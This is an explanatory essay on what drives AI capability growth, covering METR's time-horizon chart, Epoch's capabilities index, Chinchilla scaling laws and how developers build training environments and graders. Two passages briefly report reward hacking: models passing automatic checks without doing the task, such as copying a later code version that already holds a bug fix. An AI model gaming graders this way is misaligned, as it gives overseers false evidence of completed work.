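# Is AI progress automatic or inevitable? How work on specific problems sets the pace of capability growth

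## What the dispute is about, and how AI progress is measured

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write prose, answer questions and produce computer code. Newer models have generally done better on tests than older ones, but people disagree about why. Some think capability rises mainly with computing power, data and spending, and rises across most tasks together (the general-input view). Others think it rises mainly where people work on a particular kind of task (the targeted-work view). The related successive-advances view is that a steady trend consists of separate advances, each of which levels off and is replaced by another. If capability depends mainly on spending, a forecaster who knows next year's budgets can extend the trend, but if it depends on solving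 particular problems, the trend lasts only as long as people keep solving them.

Much of the argument is about a chart by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR times how long people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then plots the length of task that each model completes about half the time. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at around 16 hours. It also warned on the chart's page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

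Alarmed posts followed on social media, including one that claimed AI power was doubling every 103 days and would "eat everything". Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, is calmer but also takes the chart to show that AI capability is advancing very fast, and notes that the curve keeps its shape when the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. In *Is AI About to "Eat Everything"?* (2026), an episode of his podcast Deep Questions, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport interprets the same points as a record of two years' work on programming tools.

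### Automatic, inevitable, exponential

People in these exchanges tend to conflate three claims about AI progress, any one of which could be true without the other two. Progress is automatic if increasing general inputs would be enough to produce it, without work aimed at particular problems. It is inevitable if it would happen whatever companies, governments or researchers chose to do. It is exponential if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, like money at compound interest.

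If extra computing power made models better at everything with no further thought from anyone, progress would be automatic. It would not be inevitable, because a government that controlled the supply of chips could stop it by stopping deliveries. It would not have to be steady either. If each equal step in ability cost ten times as much as the step before, the gains would shrink when budgets grew by a fixed sum each year.

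Or suppose that every gain took a team of specialists years of work on a single field, and that so many rival firms and states wanted the results that another team always took over when one gave up. Progress would then be inevitable, but it would always depend on targeted work and might add only one new field a year.

Computer chips are a near example of exponential growth that was neither automatic nor inevitable. Intel cofounder Gordon Moore saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that the doubling would continue. The pattern held for more than 50 years, as The Indian Express recounts in *How do you measure an AI boom?* Engineers sustained it by solving one manufacturing problem after another, and the companies that paid them could have funded less of this work.

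Calling growth exponential also requires a scale on which equal distances represent equal amounts. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. This objection applies to both measures described below.

### How a current system is made

Developers start with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to make the correct tokens a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and considerable skill at tasks it wasn't explicitly trained to do.

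Post-training then prepares the model for use. Some of it trains the model to imitate good answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a check scores the attempts, and the training program makes the steps behind the successful ones more likely. Developers call a simulated task with such an automatic check a training environment. Mathematics and coding suit the method because a program can compare an answer with a known one or run the code to test whether it works. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review reporting.

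Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers. A model processes all the text so far before producing each token, so writing out its working first adds computation and makes a correct answer more likely. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early "reasoning model" trained to do this.

The harness (METR calls it a "scaffold") is the ordinary software around the model. A model on its own only outputs tokens. In Newport's description, a coding harness prompts the model for a plan and works through it step by step, calling the model when it needs code, operating other software tools and checking whether each step worked. Programmers can improve a harness without retraining the model.

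A better score can come from any of these sources, and they don't all support the same side of the dispute. Pre-training on more text with more chips is the closest to a general input. Building a harness for programmers is clearly targeted work. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it uses a lot of computing power, but someone also has to choose and build the environments.

### The time horizon

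*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR used human time partly because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, as it explained in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The other reason was that the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

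The calculation goes like this:

1. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours this is two hours, the square root of one times four.) Where it has no reliable timings it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.
2. It picks a harness for the model, tries the pair out on a small practice set, and then runs it six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got past the automatic check without really doing the task.
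3. It fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% in a smooth S shape, to predict the chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half.

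Take an invented model that attempts five tasks at each of four lengths, six times each:

| Human time | Successes in 30 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 24 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6 | 20% |

A curve with $h$ = 2 hours and $\beta$ = 1 passes through all four points, so the model's 50% horizon is two hours, even though the set contains no two-hour task. (Newport describes the chart as plotting the longest task a model completes at least half the time, which is close but leaves out the curve.) The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only 30 minutes. The gap can be just as wide for real models. Newport reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon off the chart as about three hours, against 16 hours at 50%.

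A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors explained the limits of the horizon measure. The horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work alone. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also vary enormously by field. They are similar for mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for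 using a computer by sight, and an AI's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human timings rest on a very small and biased sample of people. METR's note has a reasonable answer for the long-run trend. Because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, timing errors hardly change the slope, which the note's author still stands by. The answer is weaker for recent models, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, and a consistent error in the lengths assigned to them could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

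The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty, even when the timings are perfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

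METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work because they are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR therefore compares a horizon to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, rather than to a day's work by someone who knows the project. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. That puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time near or below two to four hours, five months after METR's chart had reached 16 hours. The comparison is loose because the models and scoring differ, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a fair case that tests with mechanical scoring select for clear-cut tasks.

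METR has tried to narrow this gap. It published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the update included far longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

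Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. When a benchmark saturates, the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to deal with this problem by combining many benchmarks, 41 in one edition, into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams.

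Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability (its ECI), $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Nobody decides beforehand which benchmarks are hard. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks; a computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that best fit all the scores together. Two models with no test in common can still go on the same scale, provided that other models took some of each one's tests.

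The zero and unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it is meaningless to say that one model has twice the ECI of another. The same ECI gain can also raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but as ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

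The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line while METR's chart curves steeply upward, but even progress in every field could produce both shapes. In the two formulas, the ECI takes the place of the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI corresponds to repeated doubling of the time horizon. Newport takes the difference in shape as a sign that programming is a special case, but the shapes alone can't show that. A better test is whether a model departs from the earlier trend on one measure while staying on trend on the other. Marcus argues this way in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, saying that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI.

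The index also cannot show whether abilities rise together, because the method produces one number per model whether they do or not. Epoch publishes separate scores for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, but it scales them all to the level of the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore warns against reading these scores as evidence that the fields have improved at the same rate.

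Neither measure records what caused a gain. Epoch fits the ECI from benchmark scores, without assuming how capability relates to computing power or training time. Each point on METR's chart represents a model together with its harness, so a gain may come from improvements in either. METR's note also concedes that any task that can be graded automatically can serve as a training environment, and that companies train their models extensively in such environments. To avoid overstating performance on real work, an automatically graded test would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which METR's author calls hard to achieve.

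## The case that progress follows from computing power, data and money

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared rising computer performance to a flood spreading over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by the time he wrote. It would cover the peaks within another half-century if it kept rising at the same rate. The physicist Max Tegmark reused the image in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). It fits the general-input view because a single rising flood reaches every ability without separate work on each.

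In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) bases the picture on the history of the field. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machine running a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. According to Moravec, AI stalled for those thirty years. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and soon programs could read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

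Computer chess avoided the stall. Its prestige attracted sponsors who lent their best machines, and chess programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world champion level in 1997. This comparison is the best part of Moravec's argument, because chess researchers worked in the same decades as other AI researchers but had more computing power. However, the sponsors also paid for talented programmers and chip designers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

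Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later drew a general rule from this kind of history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding what people know about the task. This helps for about as long as a typical research project lasts. Soon afterwards, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler program that can use it overtakes theirs.

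One of Sutton's examples is chess. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and he describes their dismay when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That program, IBM's Deep Blue, was less general than Sutton's description of it. According to Moravec, its chess chips did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS but could only play chess, while its general-purpose part ran at only about 1,000 MIPS. Its builders had also worked with grandmasters to tune how it scored positions.

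### Scaling laws

Since 2020 people who hold the general-input view have had more than history to go on. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later cofounded Anthropic, and his colleagues found that a language model's prediction error follows a power law: multiplying the size of the model by a given factor always reduces the error by about the same proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

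$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, or prediction error. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better.
- $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
- $E$ is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can always know how a sentence will go on.
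- $A$ and $a$ set how much error comes from having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- $B$ and $b$ do the same for having too little training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.28. Computing power enters the formula through $N$ and $D$, because training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

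Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size of the Chinchilla model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results. The formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(70 \times 10^{9})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

Now suppose the developer has ten times the computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, so each grows by the square root of ten, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The two middle terms fall to 0.0564 and 0.1182, and the error falls to about 1.865. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

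The published coefficients were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and found that the formula didn't fit them. The Chinchilla team had rounded $b$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the 2022 paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. One symptom was a recommended ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although the team had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their two other estimation methods. The corrected fit has $E$ = 1.8172, $A$ = 482.01, $B$ = 2085.43, $a$ = 0.3478 and $b$ = 0.3658, and gives a ratio of around 20.

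| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Error, published fit | Error, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |

In the corrected fit, the first tenfold increase in computing power lowers the error by 0.053 and the second by only 0.035. Each increase removes about a third of the error above the floor $E$, so halving that error takes about 50 times the computing power. The correction also raises the floor, which leaves Chinchilla about 0.157 above it instead of 0.247. The estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the formula is a poor guide to how much improvement is left.

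The general pattern has held up better than the coefficients. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results when they trained only on web pages or only on computer code. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same formula to diffusion models, which refine many tokens in parallel instead of generating them in order. It found similar growth rates for the best model size and amount of data, but the best allocation used 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a correspondingly smaller model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of data to parameters barely changes as budgets grow because $a$ and $b$ are almost equal.

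*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the two groups widened. This makes the formula less reliable for forecasting a model several generations away than for planning the next one.

The formula doesn't include performance on any useful task, so the general-input view also needs evidence that lower prediction error brings wider ability. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, provides some evidence. Both used the same computing power, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including college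 mathematics and formal logic. On BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests, it did worse on only four of 62 tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues had made hardly any changes aimed at particular subjects, so this broad improvement is what we should expect if the general-input view is right. However, the comparison covers only two models, and most of the tests required short answers rather than the long projects on which METR now measures progress.

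### What Amodei, Altman and Kaplan have claimed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, held this view before scaling laws made it popular. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (13 February 2026). The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven inputs: the amount of computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

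Amodei told Patel that this was "a hypothesis I still hold" and that it now covered reinforcement learning too. Other companies had published results in which scores on mathematics contests rose with the logarithm of training time, and he said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law comparable to the one for pre-training. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for the broader claim.

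His confidence has grown since 2019, when he first saw the scaling trends and put the odds of their leading to something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" at about even. In 2026 he gave 90% for reaching it within ten years. Most of his remaining technical doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also conceded that he wouldn't have predicted "the specific direction of code", so a list of general inputs may forecast the overall pace well without explaining why one field moved ahead of the rest.

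The list also covers more than the spending that the name "big blob of compute" suggests. A company can buy chips and train for longer, but someone has to decide which data are good and broad enough and which objective will keep working as training scales up. Amodei hypothesizes that a few such choices work for every task, so developers don't need a new method for each one.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a simpler claim in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, raising spending from $100 million to $1 billion brings the same improvement as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion. The scaling law supports his claim that steady improvement requires multiplying the resources, but not that each tenfold increase brings the same improvement. In the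 table above, the second tenfold increase reduces error by less than the first. His rule could still be right if later reductions in error add more ability than earlier reductions of the same size, but nobody can check this if Lewis is right that no measure of capability has equal steps.

Kaplan's 2020 result is narrower because it concerns prediction error, not intelligence. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the recommended split of a budget between a larger model and more data but kept the power law.

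### Did human design ever leave?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the successful methods of the day relied heavily on human design. The networks that labelled images worked well because their designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many times as much training. Designers had not built in colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person would make, because stop signs are red.

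A bigger training set might fix that mistake. Brooks replies that people would have to assemble and label it, which is another way of building in knowledge. People also choose each network's structure, how to train it and the special chips it runs on. He concludes that an honest comparison of methods has to count everything each method requires, including human ingenuity wherever it is now needed.

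Brooks is right that AI still depends on human ingenuity, but that is compatible with Sutton's argument. In a later interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*, September 2025), Sutton agreed that the lesson is only that hand-tuning scales much worse than computing power, not that it fails. Much of the design work that Brooks lists also serves many tasks. For example, engineers can design a system once to handle objects anywhere in an image, and that design helps it recognize both cats and road signs.

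In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives the example of AlexNet, the program behind a leap in image recognition in 2012. A researcher from 1989 would have recognised its network and training method. Karpathy gives most of the credit to thousands of engineers who had made chips faster, hard drives bigger and graphics processors easier to program. Hardly any of them were working on image recognition. Their work was human effort, but it still supports the general-input view because most of it went into resources that any program could use. The labelled photographs were an exception, since people had prepared them specifically for image recognition.

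The objection is stronger where such task-specific labour keeps growing. Patel asked Amodei why a system that can really learn would need billions of dollars of data and purpose-built training environments to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei compared the environments to the text used in pre-training. GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, coped badly with other kinds of text. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sweep of the internet. Developers had started reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, moved on to code and were now adding many other tasks, and he expected this breadth to help models generalise again.

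If Amodei is right, each training environment is one more piece of general training data, like a web page. Otherwise developers are teaching skills one at a time, and spending on human work will keep rising with the number of skills. His interview with Patel includes no figures that would show which is true, and he acknowledged that it is a real puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words.

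Sutton is not sure that language models fit his lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in large amounts of human knowledge and may reach the limits of the data on the internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the lesson. Someone can therefore accept everything in *The Bitter Lesson* and still doubt that spending more on today's methods will be enough.

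### The conditions attached

A scaling law predicts the error of a training run of a given size, but not when anyone will start the run or what it will cost. The inputs also have to exist. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that making the best use of computing power takes about 21 trillion tokens of text for a model with one trillion parameters, and about 216 trillion for one with ten trillion. They fitted their formula to runs that used less than one full pass of their data, so it doesn't cover runs that have to repeat text because new text has run out.

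Developers can also have commercial reasons to depart from the recommended ratio. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies often train a smaller model on far more text per parameter because it is cheaper to run.

Sutton wrote in 2019 that more computation "inevitably becomes available", meaning that its price keeps falling. In 2025 he called the lesson as a whole an observation about one 70-year period that need not apply to the next. Brooks had already warned that improvements in individual chips were slowing. As they slow, growth in computing power depends more on larger budgets. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of matching the human brain, but he didn't expect anyone to devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person. He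 concluded that AI would have to wait until the computing power was affordable.

Fortune (2026) reported after Amodei's interview that the largest technology companies are now committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending. Anthropic's plans were more cautious. Amodei expects computing power to keep producing better models, but he said that even a slight miscalculation in buying it could ruin the company.

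## The case that progress comes from work on specific problems

A company that can afford the chips still has to decide what its models should practise and prepare the material for it. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes how much work this takes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter of 17 December 2025 in his newsletter, The Batch. Early large language models had broad knowledge because developers trained them on the public web, which covers almost every topic. Progress got harder once developers had used nearly all of it. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove poor and duplicate passages, and paraphrase others. Teaching a model to use a web browser can take even more work, because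 developers have to build many simulated settings in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

Ng calls this process "piecemeal", but he expects it to keep producing rapid progress, partly because models do generalise to a limited degree. On this view, progress can be fast because a large industry can work on hundreds of kinds of task at once, but the gains would end if the work stopped.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Tülu 3 models, argues in *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an article in his newsletter Interconnects, that "AI researchers solve domains when we focus on them, not really by accident." He says popular benchmarks are training goals, so a sharp rise in scores within 18 months of a benchmark's release doesn't show that models are getting better at everything. Companies can't honestly train on the test questions, but they commonly pay thousands to millions of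 dollars for new data that look practically identical. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard sets of questions, came out when leading models scored between 0 and 5%. Soon afterwards, models whose training could have included data in the same format scored above 20%.

General inputs also matter in his account. On MATH, a set of problems that were extremely hard for the models of the early 2020s, larger models first made accurate answers feasible, and companies then quickly added suitable training data. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the targeted work. If researchers choose problems that scaling has just made solvable, fields will improve soon after people focus on them, even where scaling caused most of the improvement.

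Newport compares AI developers to explorers on a river who keep passing the mouths of tributaries. He prefers this to the image of a rising flood, which Tegmark borrowed from Moravec and which Newport considers the wrong picture. Each tributary is a possible use of the technology, and nobody knows how far up it a boat can get until someone tries. Programming turned out to be navigable for a very long way, like the Hudson, but developers trying to build an assistant that handles all of someone's email soon ran into rapids and shallow water. Great progress on one use is therefore no reason to expect the same on the next.

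However, a better pre-trained model could help with many uses at once, just as a better boat would help the explorers on every tributary. Newport thinks this source of improvement largely ended in the summer of 2024, when OpenAI found that more pre-training no longer brought obvious leaps in ability. It can't have ended entirely, because when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said that the model's improvements included pre-training, as The Batch reported.

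### What the labour implies about the models

Dwarkesh Patel, who questioned Amodei about purpose-built training environments, had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the need for them shows that today's models learn poorly. A supply chain of companies now builds these environments, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close.

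One of Patel's examples is a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner told her that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel objects that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build one training process for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable, he argues, because they pick up many such tasks without a separate training process for each.

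Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies only need these methods until they have built an automated AI researcher, which could then work out how machines should learn. He answers that such a researcher wouldn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so the companies' spending on office skills suggests that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. This is weak evidence, because a company can sell office skills now while it pursues automated research. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for an Epoch AI newsletter. One founder said that AI companies concentrate on what is valuable and what is quantifiable, and that office work is both.

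The second reply is that it costs less to teach a skill once than to have the model learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools. The reply also weakens his either-or argument, because teaching common skills in advance would save money even if the model could learn on the job. His argument is stronger for knowledge specific to one employer, which no supplier can teach in advance. He expects real progress on learning from experience, but thinks reaching human level may take another five to ten years.

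### How developers teach a model a new kind of task

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a company that wants its model to make good PowerPoint presentations. The company first has to decide what counts as success. This is partly a matter of taste, so a supplier may hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for marking. CNN's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes similar work in medicine. Doctors working through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, agree on a rubric with colleagues in their field and grade the model's answers against it.

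Next, the developer collects good examples. Experts can write them, or a stronger model can generate them, a shortcut called distillation. The model then learns to predict the tokens of these examples, much as it learned to predict web text in pre-training. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning. It is much cheaper than reinforcement learning and gives the model a basic grasp of the task.

The developer or a supplier also builds the training environment. It contains a copy of the software and defines the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code. Each task has an instruction and a grader. In a copy of Excel, for instance, the instruction might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference answer. Making the grader reliable takes many rounds of checking, because models find ways to get a high score without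 doing the work. A model asked to fix a bug, for example, may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

Then the model practises. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at one task, and the grader gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. A common method, GRPO, turns each score $r_i$ into a weight:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the 64 attempts and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. If only two attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of about 5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so training strongly reinforces the rare successes. If half succeed, the weights are 1 and −1. If all 64 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, however much computing power the attempts used.

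Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model could already solve at least 2 or 3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of producing at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is only about 6%. So reinforcement learning works best on tasks where the model already succeeds occasionally after earlier training. Lambert also wrote in 2025 that the method suited fields already covered in pre-training, and that using it to teach models entirely new fields was a new area of research. General improvements in pre-training therefore help determine which tasks developers can usefully work on next.

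A harness connects the trained model to real software, and the developer measures the result. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese data industry, describes buyers who now run ablations, training with and without a dataset to see whether it helps. Some have blacklisted suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. An ablation is the right kind of test for the targeted-work view because it can change only the targeted data while keeping the model, computing power and date the same, but companies seldom publish the results.

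After that, the work starts again with harder tasks. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. Another wanted tasks that draw on shared skills, so at least some developers design this work hoping it will carry over to other tasks.

### An open example

*Tülu 3* (2024) documents the process in unusual detail, because its developers released the data, the code and the complete recipe along with the models. They used three training methods:

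1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate good answers.
2. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Training made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards let the model attempt problems and rewarded it only when an automatic check confirmed the answer.

Only the third method needs an automatic check. The second needs only a judgment about which of two answers is better, so it can improve writing or advice as well as mathematics, although people may disagree.

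The team used some of its tests during development and held others back as "unseen" evaluations. It also cleaned existing training sets by removing material that overlapped with the benchmarks. Both precautions address Lambert's worry that a rising score may reflect only practice on nearly identical questions.

The team's recipe was piecemeal, but in one case work on a single skill improved others too. Lambert recalls that a small set of synthetic examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily optimising a score.

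The contribution of each training stage seems to vary by developer. ChinaTalk reports that reinforcement learning produced the major gains in the French company Mistral's Large 4, while supervised fine-tuning seemed to matter more for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese companies may get more from fine-tuning because they do more distillation. If so, part of their progress depends on targeted work that their American competitors have already paid for.

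### What the work costs

People interviewed by Barber and Denain said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, while rare and complex software tasks cost $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Huxiu reports that in China, one record of a user's actions in an app costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a work task recorded from start to finish costs about 10,000 yuan. At those prices, 10,000 of the app records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

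Practising on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an estimate:

- One attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $7.50.
- A batch of 64 attempts costs $480.
- Five uses of the task, across experiments and final training runs, cost $2,400.

On these figures, a $200 task makes up 8% of the combined cost and a $2,000 task 45%. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has a financial interest in concluding that developers should pay for good ones, but its argument is sensible. A bad task wastes the computing power a developer uses on it, and a good task is useless without computing power. Since each input is worth little without the other, this process doesn't fit the view that progress comes only from general inputs or the view that it comes only from targeted work.

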